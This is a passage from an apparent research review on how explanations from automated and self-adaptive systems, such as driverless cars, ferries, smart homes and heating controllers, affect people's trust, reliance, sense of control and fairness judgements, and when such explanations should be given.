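Only people who received the ranges relied on the AI significantly more than people who received no explanation. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid important facts about the cases. Everyone then relied on the AI most of the time, with or without explanations, perhaps because they could no longer judge the cases well themselves. Owners of adaptive systems are often in the same position. For example, few know how fast their house loses heat.

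Driving simulators let researchers observe reliance instead of asking about it. In a 2019 experiment by Petersen and others, 38 people did a side task while the car drove. When explanations gave them a better picture of the situation, they reported more trust, spent less time watching the road and did better at the side task. Reported trust and reliance both rose, which does not always happen. Whether the added reliance was good for the drivers depends on how well the car could drive without their attention.

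In a 2018 experiment with 30 drivers, Liu and others told some of them about the limits of a partly automated car. When the system later failed to act, those drivers reacted faster and steered more safely than the drivers who had not been told. This is arguably the most useful effect in the review, but a trust questionnaire might have missed it or even shown a drop in trust.

For the same reason, greater reliance is not always a good result. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several experiments in which people relied too much on AI systems that gave fluent explanations for their answers, without checking whether the reasoning was sound.

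### Real rides and longer use

Almost all the vehicle research took place indoors. Of the 25 studies that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed, 14 used driving simulators and eight showed videos filmed or simulated from inside a car. Others used virtual reality or still pictures. One team tested explanations in real traffic, but a professional driving instructor gave them.

This matters especially for trust, which Lee and See define in terms of situations where a person is uncertain and vulnerable, because nobody in a simulator can be hurt. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. A frightened passenger might value an explanation more than a student in a laboratory does, or might be too frightened for one on a screen to help. The autonomous shuttle mentioned earlier ran in real traffic, and its display affected only some of the passengers' ratings.

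The choice of participants may also distort the results. Six of the 25 studies recruited people at technical institutes, who tended to trust the technology before they had seen it operate.

People's expectations of explanations are an even poorer guide. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 27 of 30 people believed they would trust an autonomous vehicle significantly more if it could explain its actions. They may have been right about themselves, but the experiments suggest that the gain would usually be small. People who feel uneasy when a car does something odd may assume that an explanation would relieve the unease, without considering what else might be causing it.

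Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, describe many such reasons. Personality, culture, news reports of accidents and exaggerated advertising influence people before they get into the car. Once they are inside, the weather, the traffic and the car's driving style matter too. Explanations cannot address all of these, which helps account for the missing 96%.

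Experience with the system is another influence, but a short experiment largely excludes it. The students in Koo and colleagues' experiment had half an hour in the car after a few minutes of practice. Cramer and colleagues sent another questionnaire after eight weeks, and the 53 people who replied had much the same opinions as before. But they were recalling a single session, so their answers don't show how using the program for eight weeks would have affected their opinions.

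Explanations could matter less with longer use, since people can learn how a system behaves from experience, as the British railway signallers did. An experiment compares newcomers with and without explanations, and the difference may shrink as both groups gain experience. It could also grow if people without explanations misunderstand the system in the first week and act on that misunderstanding for months. To find out, researchers could give adaptive heating controllers to a few hundred households, switch on the explanations in half of them, and count how many households in each group still let the controller set the schedule after a winter.

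### The quality of the explanation

Researchers also get different results because they test different explanations. Some studies count both "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead" as explanations, although only the second gives a reason. *When2Talk* (2026) reports that explaining why a vehicle acts can improve trust and understanding compared with describing the action alone. It also reports that people's reactions depend on risk, timing, culture, driving difficulty and whether the explanation is correct.

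Some explanations that give reasons work better than others. In one experiment that Ranjan and colleagues reviewed, explanations of why the car had *not* continued as before did better on measures related to trust than ordinary "why" explanations. Lim and colleagues found the opposite for understanding, perhaps because a passenger who has just felt the car swerve already has the alternative in mind. In the experiment with 340 participants, explanations that helped people understand the current situation produced more trust than those that only pointed out objects or those that predicted what would happen next.

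Longer explanations give mixed results. Drivers in an experiment by Koo and colleagues felt worst when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but a later experiment by Du and others found that this combination worked best. The later experiment involved cars that hand control back to the driver. Drivers in that situation need both pieces of information, so a message that would overload other drivers may help them.

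Most experimenters also wrote their explanations in advance for situations they had designed, so the explanations were correct. A self-adaptive system has to produce its own explanations while it runs, and some will be wrong. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that Tesla and Waymo already have explanatory displays in cars on the road, although researchers know very little about how errors in such explanations affect people's trust.

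## Why would an explanation change whether people accept a system?

Explanations seem to raise trust a little on average, and they could do this in at least five ways. An explanation might help people predict what a system will do next, give them grounds for trusting it, or repair their trust after it disappoints them. It might also help them correct the system, or show them respect simply by giving them a reason. Designers need to know which of these matters, because each calls for a different explanation.

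Suppose a driverless ferry stops mid-channel because a kayak is crossing ahead. The passengers cannot see the kayak and had expected to reach the other side in three minutes.

| Mechanism | What the explanation must contain | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A rule that will also hold next time | "The ferry stops when a small boat comes close and moves on once the way is clear." |
| Grounds for trust | Evidence that the ferry works soundly and for the right ends | "The sensors have detected a kayak. This ferry puts safety before the timetable." |
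| Repair | The reason why events differed from what passengers expected | "This is a normal stop, not a fault. A kayak is in the way." |
| Control | Something passengers can act on | "We are waiting for a kayak. Press the button to speak to an operator." |
| Respect | An honest reason, addressed to the people affected | "We are sorry to keep you waiting. A kayak is crossing in front of us." |

One message can work in several ways at once. If passengers in an experiment trusted the ferry more after reading "A kayak is crossing" than after seeing a blank screen, any of the five mechanisms could be responsible. Results from driverless shuttles, which also make safety manoeuvres that passengers do not expect, are just as hard to interpret. In *Transparency in highly automated shuttles* (2025), DLR, the German Aerospace Center, reports that targeted information helps passengers understand the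 shuttles and improves their experience, which would fit all five mechanisms. To separate them, researchers have to look at who benefits from an explanation, and when.

### Prediction

People form a mental model, or working idea, of how a system behaves. If an explanation improves that model, later behaviour should surprise them less. A passenger who has learned that the ferry stops for small boats may hardly notice the next stop. On this account, explanations should help newcomers most, and people who can predict the system well should trust it more.

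In experiments, explanations usually improve understanding, but there is less evidence that better understanding increases trust. In the experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler, drivers who understood an automated car better did not trust it more. In another, 199 people studied an algorithm that made university admissions decisions. Some kinds of explanation improved their understanding, but their trust depended on neither the explanation nor how well they understood the algorithm.

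A recent experiment seems to suggest the opposite. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained the predictions of seven machine-learning models, covering subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw the charts once without text and once with an explanation written by a language model. With the text, people rated their understanding of the models 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in the predictions 0.26 points higher.

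The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one effect occurs through another. They estimated that 0.24 points of the gain in trust came through the gain in perceived understanding, and that almost none came through any other route.

This supports the prediction account less than it seems to. Truss and colleagues point out that they measured perceived understanding but did not vary it independently, so their analysis cannot establish that it caused the trust. People rated both after each chart, and someone who liked the page might have rated both higher. The texts could also have raised trust directly. People who read the one about circuit boards learned that inspectors using such charts had detected 93% of defects, up from 82%, which is a reason to trust the model even for someone who cannot follow the chart.

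The experiment also measured only whether people felt they understood. Among users of Cramer and colleagues' art program, that feeling was unrelated to actual understanding. A better test would record whether passengers who can predict when the ferry will stop are more likely to come back.

### Grounds for trust

In Lee and See's account, trust in automation depends on three kinds of information. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. *Process* is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A passenger can judge performance from the ferry's record, but she usually needs someone to explain its process and purpose.

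An explanation of a single action mainly describes the system's process. For example, "The sensors have detected a kayak" shows that the ferry can detect small boats and responds sensibly to them. Such an explanation reveals the system's purpose only if it also mentions a priority, such as putting safety before the timetable.

Lee and See argue that trust is more robust when it has several bases. A passenger who knows only that the ferry has never had an accident may not understand a sudden stop, while one who also knows that it gives way to small boats can see the stop as part of that policy. They also expect trust to suffer when the bases conflict, for example if the operator advertised caution and the ferry then cut in front of a kayak. Much of their evidence for these points comes from research on trust between people, such as managers and their staff.

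There is some evidence that people distinguish between a system's performance, process and purpose. When researchers analysed data from earlier experiments, they found that questions about these measured three distinct things. Scores on this questionnaire were only weakly related to scores on another trust questionnaire, so the choice of scale matters here too.

Different kinds of explanation may also affect different beliefs about a system. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) cites an online-shopping experiment in which some kinds of explanation made a recommendation program seem more competent, while others made it seem more benevolent or more honest. *Explaining AI in Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing explanations that stress technical skill with explanations that stress care for the user, and measuring both whether people trust the car and whether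 they intend to adopt it.

This account differs most clearly from the prediction account when an explanation exposes a fault in the system. A passenger who learns that a car often fails to detect cyclists can predict its behaviour better, but she has less reason to trust it. In one experiment, passengers in an autonomous vehicle became more anxious when detailed explanations revealed errors in what the vehicle had detected. So people seem to treat explanations as evidence for or against a system.

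### Repair after a disappointment

Perhaps people are interested in explanations only when something unexpected happens. Passengers who can see the kayak, or who are not in a hurry, might ignore the ferry's message, while someone who thinks the ferry has broken down would read it carefully. If so, an experiment that averages over everyone will find a small effect even if the explanation makes a large difference to a few people.

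Kizilcec tested this with 103 students on an online course, who marked their own essays and then received grades based on the marks of other students. Software had adjusted these grades to allow for harsh, lenient or careless markers. One group saw only the grade. A second group also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third saw the grade, the description, the individual marks and how the software had changed them. All of them then rated the grading system. The table shows their average trust on a scale from 0 to 6.

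| What the student saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and how the software adjusts grades | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| All of this, plus the individual marks and adjustments | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students trusted the system much less than the others, except when they had read the short description. Adding the individual marks removed the benefit. The marks may have confused students, since those who saw them said they understood the system less well than those who saw only the description. Another possible reason is that the marks drew attention back to the disappointing grade. A ferry screen that counted the seconds lost to the kayak could have a similar effect.

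The result is suggestive, but the groups were small. Disappointed students' average trust was 0.70 points higher with the description than without it, while the other students' average was 0.48 points lower. Both differences narrowed the gap, though the second may be due to chance. The measure of trust also included questions about how fair the grading was and how well students understood it, so the description may have affected scores by making the grading seem fairer or easier to understand. It told students that the software corrected for harsh markers, which is good news for anyone with a low grade. Kizilcec acknowledges that an explanation may need to present the procedure as fair to work.

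A study nine times as large found less support for a moderate amount of explanation. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) gave 929 people scenarios in which an AI system allocated resources, with good or bad outcomes and three levels of transparency. They expected the middle level to do best, but found evidence against an overall effect of transparency. The outcome was the strongest single influence on perceived fairness, trust, acceptance and intention to use the system.

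Kizilcec also found no overall effect of transparency, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. An explanation could help people who get a bad outcome even if it makes no difference on average. But the ferry's punctuality probably matters more to most passengers than any explanation on its screen.

### Control

An explanation can also show people what to correct, as it did for the owners of the imaginary vacuum cleaner. On this account, people value an explanation because they can act on it, and one they cannot act on may only annoy them.

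People value control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people avoid a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, and in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) they looked for a remedy. They asked 288 people to forecast the percentile ranks of 20 school pupils on a maths test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use a statistical model, but they knew that its forecasts were wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

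Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts. All participants learned in general terms how analysts had built the model, but none received reasons for its individual forecasts. Letting participants change the forecasts therefore more than doubled the share who chose the model, without any additional explanation.

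The amount of control hardly mattered. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, 71% by up to five, and 68% by up to two. An adjustment of two percentiles does little to fix a forecast that is wrong by 17.5, so people cannot have wanted control mainly to correct the model's mistakes, and seem instead to have wanted some say in the result.

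Being able to adjust the model also affected what people thought of it. In a third experiment, participants made ten forecasts and then chose a method for the next ten. Thirty per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. The difference may partly reflect experience, because only the first group had made their own forecasts and seen how they turned out.

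The effect also occurs with human forecasts. In a further experiment, letting people make small adjustments raised their use of another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and their use of the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

### Could control replace explanation?

Explanation and control can have opposite effects on users. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested both in one experiment. Participants imagined sorting their boss's emails with software that labelled each one "hockey" or "baseball" and got a quarter wrong. Some saw which three words had most influenced each decision. Some could give feedback, either by correcting the label or by naming the words that should count. The table shows how many agreed that they would feel frustrated using the software.

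| Feedback | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% |
| Correct the label | 27% | 62% |
| Name the important words | 23% | 48% |

Explanations also lowered trust and willingness to use the software, while giving feedback raised both. This fits the idea that people dislike seeing a fault they cannot fix. It also fits the grounds-for-trust account, since the highlighted words were often evidence of a poor method. Participants believed their feedback would change the software, but it never did, so here too they responded to having a say rather than to better results.

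Other studies also favour control, though less clearly. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) found that people trusted a robot coach more when it gave them control and little information (average score 4.46) than when it gave them a lot of information and no control (4.10). In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, 36 people rode in a simulated driverless car, and optional control buttons raised trust among those who liked the buttons. This result is weak because those people may have liked the car in general.

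However, in an experiment with software that detects objects in pictures, people who corrected its mistakes came to trust it less, even when it improved afterwards. Perhaps correcting mistakes makes them more noticeable.

If acceptance is the only aim, then, a manufacturer might do better to add a control, even a small one, than an explanation. But people often need reasons to use a control well. If an owner doesn't know why her heating controller starts early and cancels every early start, her house will be cold at seven. In the third forecasting experiment, people who chose to adjust the model without limit were wrong by 20.3 percentiles on average, while those who could adjust it by no more than ten were wrong by 17.9. The unchanged model had an error of 18.2, about the same as the second group.

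Explanation matters most when people have detailed control over a system. It is hard, for example, to tell software which words to use without knowing which ones it already uses. When Smith-Renner and colleagues repeated their experiment with software that was right about 95% of the time, asking people to name the important words without an explanation reduced their trust.

Giving passengers control can also be dangerous. A passenger who could order the ferry to move on might make it hit the kayak. The operator could safely offer a button that calls a member of staff or takes the ferry back to the quay, but a button that did almost nothing would deceive passengers, even if they liked it. Passenger controls also wouldn't help an accident investigator.

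### Respect

Finally, people may value being given a reason as a form of fair treatment, regardless of what they learn from it. This idea comes from research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept bad outcomes more readily when they consider the procedure fair. Giving reasons and giving people a say are separate parts of a fair procedure. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) applies both to algorithms that make decisions for groups of people.

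*Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) tested explanations together with the chance to contest a decision. Explanations led people to rate the information they received as fairer, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Both contributed to how fair people found the decision overall, but the study found no interaction between them. If explanations mattered only as a means of control, we would expect them to help more when people could contest the decision. The result suggests that people also value reasons for their own sake, although it concerns judgements of fairness rather than willingness to use a system.

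An apparent demand for respectful treatment can also turn out to be mainly about trust. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that people consider an AI judge less fair than a human one, and that the gap narrows when the AI judge holds a hearing and gives decisions that people can interpret. The gap came mainly from beliefs about how accurate the judge was and how thoroughly it considered the case, which are closer to grounds for trust.

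A strict test would give recipients a reason they can neither learn from nor act on. Experiments with "placebo" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, come close, but recipients may mistake an empty reason for a real one and think they have learned something.

Respect probably matters most when a system evaluates people. A student with a low grade or a defendant in court can feel wronged if nobody gives a reason. A ferry that waits for a kayak isn't evaluating its passengers, so they may want to know what is happening without feeling owed a justification.

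## Which actions do people want explained?

People mostly want explanations when a system does something unexpected or risky, and seldom for routine behaviour. They differ considerably in what else they want explained, and the explanations they ask for are not always the ones that would help them most.

### Eight situations in a smart home

*Cases for Explainable Software Systems* (Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang, 2021) describes eight kinds of situation that can puzzle users of a smart system, and illustrates each with a scene involving two people, Alice and Bob.

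| Kind of situation | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order conflicts with the user's own rule | Bob turns on the dishwasher at 7 pm and it does not start. | He once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. |
| The order conflicts with another user's activity | Bob tries to raise the blinds and they stay down. | Alice is watching a film with a projector. |
| Circumstances make the order unwise | A household robot does not hang the washing on the balcony. | It will probably rain in the next few hours. |
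| Something is missing | The coffee machine does not start. | It has run out of beans. |
| The system has a fault | A robot vacuum cleaner never reaches the kitchen. | It is spinning on the spot because someone needs to refit its bumper. |
| The user has made a mistake | The printer keeps using A3 paper. | Alice's phone still has an old setting. |
| The system makes a suggestion | At bedtime, Alice's phone advises her to close all the windows. | The forecast is for a cold, wet night. |
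| The system acts on its own | During a party, the house dims the lights, turns down the music and locks the front door. | It is midnight, when Bob usually goes to bed. |

In six of the eight situations, the system has not carried out someone's order as expected, so the person would naturally ask "why not?" rather than "why?". Only the last situation resembles the heating controller starting early or the vacuum cleaner switching to daytime cleaning. A designer who planned explanations only for a system's own adaptations would therefore miss most of this list.

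Sadeghi and colleagues drew the situations from typical uses of smart homes and earlier research, and do not claim the list is complete. The list is useful as a checklist, but not for estimating how often each situation occurs or how many people would want an explanation.

They also say that, in any of these situations, the need for an explanation rises with the complexity of the decision and the cost of the action, and falls as the behaviour becomes more familiar. For example, a grower advised by a system to lower the temperature in a greenhouse with hundreds of seeds will care more about the reason than someone who receives a film recommendation. Turning up the humidity because it has dropped below a fixed level needs less explanation than a decision based on an analysis of the user's habits.

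These factors are plausible, but they can conflict, and Sadeghi and colleagues do not say how to weigh them. For example, a greenhouse vent that opens every afternoon is behaving familiarly but could still ruin the crop. Small costs can also add up. Each change to the imaginary vacuum cleaner's schedule was trivial, and its owners became puzzled only because repeated changes had increased their electricity bill.

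### Strange manoeuvres

In *Exploration of Smart Infrastructure for Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles*, Wiegand (2020) recorded when people asked for explanations during simulated rides. The 17 rides were based on reports, videos and news stories of real automated cars behaving oddly. In one, the car stopped at a green light, in another it waited more than a minute to turn left, and in a third it stayed behind a slow truck it could have overtaken.

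Twenty-six people took all 17 rides in a driving simulator. They could not control the car. They could press a button whenever they wanted an explanation, although they never received one. They also said aloud what they noticed and why they thought the car was behaving as it did.

Participants pressed the button for an explanation on about two-thirds of the rides, after an average of 24 seconds. Almost all the requests came while the car was still behaving strangely. Only three rides drew requests from fewer than half the participants: a brief stop during a right turn, an unnecessary lane change, and a drive with hard braking and quick turns.

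Two of the rides were identical except for how long the car stopped in the middle of a right turn. Fewer than half the participants asked why when it stopped for five seconds, but at least half did when it stopped for 20 seconds. A long delay may make people more curious or more worried, although it also gives them more time to press the button.

The need for an explanation can also disappear once the reason for an action becomes visible. On one ride the car stopped abruptly, and after a while a child crossed the road in front of it. Reactions were mostly positive, and some participants said they would not have noticed the child themselves. But at least half had asked for an explanation, presumably before they saw the child.

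Wiegand also sorted 2,499 of the participants' remarks by topic. The wish to intervene or change the car's driving came up slightly more often than the wish for an explanation (154 times versus 138), even though the participants knew they had a button for explanations and none for control. This fits the evidence that people value control.

The experiment probably overstates how often passengers would want explanations on an ordinary journey. Someone had already found each of these manoeuvres strange, the button reminded participants that they could ask, and 22 of the 26 had said they like more information when a train is disrupted. The experiment also included no normal driving for comparison.

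### Ordinary driving

*To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) did include normal driving. Eighteen people, most of them students, watched 38 short clips filmed from cars. They imagined being passengers in a self-driving car and rated, from 1 to 10, how necessary an explanation was in each clip.

The average ratings ranged from 2.3 for one clip to 8.2 for another, so the situation clearly mattered. Shen and colleagues then calculated how strongly the ratings correlated with what happened in the clips:

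| What the clip showed | Correlation with the need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| A near crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Parking | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| A stop sign | 0.01 |

Stop signs made almost no difference to whether people wanted an explanation, although Shen and colleagues had expected people to want one whenever the car slowed down, as it does for a stop sign. They suggest that people want explanations when the car does something unexpected, but they had not yet tested this. The result for pedestrians is consistent with this, since a pedestrian makes a mistake more serious without necessarily making the car's behaviour surprising.

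A near crash is both surprising and dangerous, so these clips cannot show which of the two makes people want an explanation. But surprise also occurs without danger. In another study, people rode on real motorways in a car that gave them the experience of automated driving. They reported moments of surprise even when nothing critical was happening, often without any clear fault in the driving.

All the correlations are weak. Even near crashes account for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings, largely because participants disagreed about the same clips. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around their average, was 2.97 for a typical clip. Picking numbers from 1 to 10 at random would have given about 2.9.

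They agreed most about a clip in which the car had to brake suddenly (standard deviation 2.1) and least about one in which it gradually sped up (3.4). A designer can therefore be fairly confident that passengers will want an emergency explained, but has little basis for guessing what a particular passenger will want explained about ordinary driving.

Some of the disagreement came from differences in how people drive. Shen and colleagues classed participants as aggressive drivers if they habitually drove fast, changed lanes unnecessarily or described themselves as aggressive. These participants gave ratings 18% lower on average, perhaps because they were more used to abrupt manoeuvres.

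Attention correlated with the ratings about as strongly as near crashes did (0.19). People who watched a clip more closely thought an explanation was more necessary, although eventful clips may also have held their attention better. Either way, a passenger reading a book may not care about a lane change that the person next to her wants explained.

### Everyday software

Asking people directly whether they want an explanation encourages them to say yes. In *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems*, Droste, Deters and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by asking 84 people what had confused or frustrated them about the last three programs they had used, and what else they would like to know about those programs. Most were everyday products such as messaging apps, email and office software. Three of the researchers then looked through the answers for signs that people needed an explanation.

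Droste and colleagues found 315 needs for explanation across 252 programs, an average of 1.25 per program. Participants in Bunt, Lount and Lauzon's study wanted an explanation in only 7% of their diary entries, but that study asked about separate occasions, while Droste and colleagues asked about everything people remembered of using a program. Someone can use an email program hundreds of times and want an explanation only once, when a message ends up in the wrong folder.

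Some of the needs for explanation concerned the software's behaviour, including unexpected actions, crashes, how an algorithm worked, and what would happen if the user did something. Many others were not about why software had acted as it did. For example, one participant wanted to know how to quote and reply to a message in a group chat.

A self-adaptive system may have to explain both why it did something and how to change what it does. The owner of a heating controller might ask why the boiler started at half past four, or how to stop it from doing so on Sundays. An accurate account of why the boiler started would not help her with the second question.

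According to Droste and colleagues, Unterbusch and others studied 1,730 reviews of eight smartphone apps and distinguished two kinds of need for explanation. Some users wanted only an explanation, while others had a different problem, such as an error, that an explanation might make less frustrating but could not solve.

Reviews overrepresent serious problems because people seldom write one unless something has annoyed them. The survey by Droste and colleagues also covers smaller problems, but it relies on memory, so it probably misses brief moments of confusion.

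Chazette and Schneider (2020) argue in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement* that transparency is becoming more important for software in general because people depend on software in so much of daily life. In earlier research that Droste and colleagues summarise, explanations mostly made software more transparent and easier to learn, but they could make it either easier or harder to use and understand. Droste and colleagues also warn that explanations inserted at random can worsen the user's experience.

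### What people ask and what they need to know

People's questions depend on what they think has happened. In *Investigating Car Drivers' Information Demand after Safety and Security Critical Incidents*, Gröber, Fassl and colleagues (2021) gave 60 American car owners two imaginary situations. In one, a partly automated car crashed into a row of construction barrels while the driver was answering a text message. In the other, the car did not unlock until the driver pressed the key a second time.

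Seventeen participants read that a hacker was responsible, 19 read about a technical fault, and 24 received no explanation. All then described what they thought had happened and what the car should tell them.

In both situations, participants wanted to know what had gone wrong and why, and many wanted a warning. Their other questions varied with the cause they had in mind:

| Believed cause | What people also wanted to know |
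|---|---|
| A technical fault | The condition of the car or key, including any damage or error codes |
| A hacker | Who did it, when and how, and how to prevent it from happening again |
| Their own mistake | How to use the car or key properly |
| A limit of the car's design | How the car had reached its decision |

Only participants who had read about a hacker suspected one. Of the 24 who received no explanation for the faulty key, 13 mentioned a weak battery and six thought they might have pressed the button badly. If a thief really had cloned the key, these people would have asked about batteries or how to press the button. But 14 of the 17 who read that someone might have cloned the key said they would contact the police or the manufacturer.

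A system that only answers questions would therefore fail people who have misunderstood the situation. The owner of the vacuum cleaner might ask whether electricity has become more expensive and get a correct answer, without learning that her walks at night have changed the cleaning schedule.

People can also stop looking for the real reason once they have a plausible theory. Wiegand found that participants who initially blamed the car's sensors tended to keep blaming them throughout the experiment. One concluded that the car always had trouble at a particular junction, although the incidents there were unrelated. Someone satisfied with a wrong theory has no reason to press a button for an explanation, so counting requests will miss some of the people who need one most.

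People can also want more information than they can use. In 2009, Lim and Dey studied demand for information about four applications that act on what they sense about the user's situation. Gröber and colleagues report that people wanted any available information when the situation was critical, but were hardly ever satisfied with what they got. The amount of information people request in an emergency may therefore be a poor guide to how much a system should give them.

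It is also unclear which type of explanation people prefer. Shen and colleagues had participants rank four versions of a message for each clip. Two versions gave only the action, such as "I'll slow down", and two added the reason. Each pair had one version in the first person and one in the third. Participants showed a significant preference in only 16 of the 38 clips, and the researchers found nothing that those 16 had in common.

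The pattern was clearer in a larger study, in which 54 people explained a vehicle's behaviour in 14 situations and 382 others rated the explanations. The raters scored explanations that referred to a purpose, such as "It stopped to let the pedestrian cross", higher than counterfactual ones, such as "It would have kept going if the pedestrian had not been there". Designers who rely on counterfactual methods to explain learned controllers may therefore produce explanations that are faithful but that people find unsatisfying. However, a high rating does not show that an explanation improved anyone's understanding.

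### Operators, developers and bystanders

Technical experts usually have different questions from end users. Sadeghi and colleagues divide the reasons for wanting an explanation into four groups. End users want to learn how to operate a system or to understand something it has just done. Experts want to find the cause of an error or to check that a model works properly in general, for instance that it has not learned a bias from its training data.

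In this scheme, only the end user who has just been surprised needs an explanation at run time. Manuals and training can teach people how to operate a system, and experts can study their problems afterwards. A survey of 105 people suggests that drivers learning to use assistance systems tend to prefer comparisons with similar systems they already know. The installer of an adaptive heating controller could likewise explain how it differs from an ordinary timer.

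The scheme has no obvious place for an operator, such as the one who can veto switching off servers. An operator may be an expert but still needs to understand a particular action while there is time to change it. The developer who investigates the next day may need the full record, including decisions nobody questioned at the time.

Operators tend to become familiar with routine adaptations, so they may need fewer explanations than new users. But a familiar action can be dangerous if the reason for it has changed. An operator who has approved the same night-time shutdown a hundred times might still need an explanation when a broken sensor causes it.

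Explanations designed for one group can fail another. Many explainable AI techniques were built to help engineers debug and monitor models, and some researchers warn that using them unchanged in autonomous vehicles could make people's decisions worse. Pedestrians and cyclists have different needs. A cyclist at a junction probably does not care why an automated car took its route, but she needs to know whether it has detected her, and she cannot see a screen inside it.

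People can also want more technical detail after an accident. Passengers on the Trondheim ferry had little interest in technical data such as thruster information. But after reading about the crash into the barrels, some car owners in Gröber and colleagues' study wanted to know the car's speed, see a diagnostic report and learn how the car had interpreted the road, much as an accident investigator would.

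## Should the explanation come before, during or after the action?

In one driving experiment, people trusted an automated car more when it explained a manoeuvre seven seconds in advance, while explanations just after it had no measurable benefit. Most of the evidence comes from short simulated drives, though many researchers now assume that earlier is better. Outside a simulator, an early explanation may interrupt someone or turn out to be wrong.

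A heating controller that starts the boiler early on a cold night has several options:

| When the owner gets the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| Before the action | At ten in the evening, a message tells her that the boiler will probably start at about 4.30 because the night will be very cold. |
| During the action | Her phone lights up at 4.30 as the boiler starts. |
| Shortly afterwards | She reads the reason at breakfast. |
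| In a later investigation | In spring, a heating engineer goes through the winter's records to find out why the gas bill was so high. |
| On request | She presses a button whenever she wants to know. |

When explanations are given on request, the owner can ask for one before, during or after the action. Beyer and colleagues call explaining on request the simplest approach. A system can also combine options. For example, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) suggests that a car could record explanations continuously for investigators but alert its driver only at certain moments, such as when a sensor fails or conditions change substantially.

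### Before or after a car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, had 32 people take four drives each in a simulator. On every drive, the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or taking a different route. The drives differed in what a recorded voice told the participants:

- nothing
- the reason, seven seconds before the car acted ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down.")
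- the reason, within a second after the car had acted ("Roadway obstruction, changed lanes.")
- the reason in advance, with a request for permission ("Unclear lane lines, reroute?")

After each drive, participants rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7. Ratings were significantly higher with the advance explanation than on any of the other three drives. When Du and colleagues averaged the ratings from the drives with advance and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than on the silent drive.

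The advance explanation also scored better than silence on "preference", an index of adjectives much like Koo and colleagues' "machine acceptance". Preference correlated strongly with trust (0.78), so this finding adds little to the trust result.

Participants trusted the car less when it asked for permission than when it simply announced its plan, and they thought it less intelligent. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that people value control, because the people who could adjust a forecasting model were free to leave its forecasts alone, whereas these participants had to answer every time the car asked. When they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, however, they put the car that asked permission about level with the one that announced its plans, and above the other two.

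Each kind of explanation in the experiment came with different events, which makes the effect of timing less certain. The car that explained itself late had to change lanes for a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the car that explained itself early slowed down for an oversized vehicle. The researchers balanced the general types of event, but some of the difference in trust could still come from the particular events.

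A year earlier, the same team had published preliminary results from eight people in *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018). They used the same four conditions and found an average trust score of 5.9 with advance explanations and 5.6 in each of the others. None of the differences was significant, and the team drew no conclusions. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *TimelyTale*, nevertheless cite the pilot as having found that advance explanations increase trust, and cite the 2019 experiment separately for much the same result. The two are hardly independent, since the pilot was an early report on a study still in progress.

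Du and colleagues also think timing explains why earlier experiments disagreed. Three experiments with advance explanations had found benefits. Körber, Prasch and Bengler instead gave explanations 14 seconds after the car had asked drivers to take over, which improved understanding but not trust. However, these experiments differed in much more than timing, and a late explanation can evidently still inform people.

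### What an early explanation gains and costs

The usual argument for explaining early is that it prevents surprise. A passenger who knows that the car is about to brake has time to prepare and is less likely to mistake the braking for a fault. If so, early explanations should reduce anxiety, but they did not do so significantly in Du and colleagues' experiment. Anxiety averaged only 2.6 on a seven-point scale, which left little room for a reduction.

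Early explanations might also raise trust by showing that the car is competent. A car that mentions an obstacle seven seconds before reacting to it has evidently detected the obstacle early. Researchers could test this by comparing "Slowing down soon" with "Oversized vehicle ahead, slowing down soon". Both messages prevent surprise, but only the longer one shows what the car has detected.

A third advantage is that people can intervene. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a car that explains why it is about to turn, which lets the driver take the wheel if the car has missed a pedestrian. Du and colleagues could not measure this advantage for ordinary advance explanations because participants could not take control of the car once it was driving itself.

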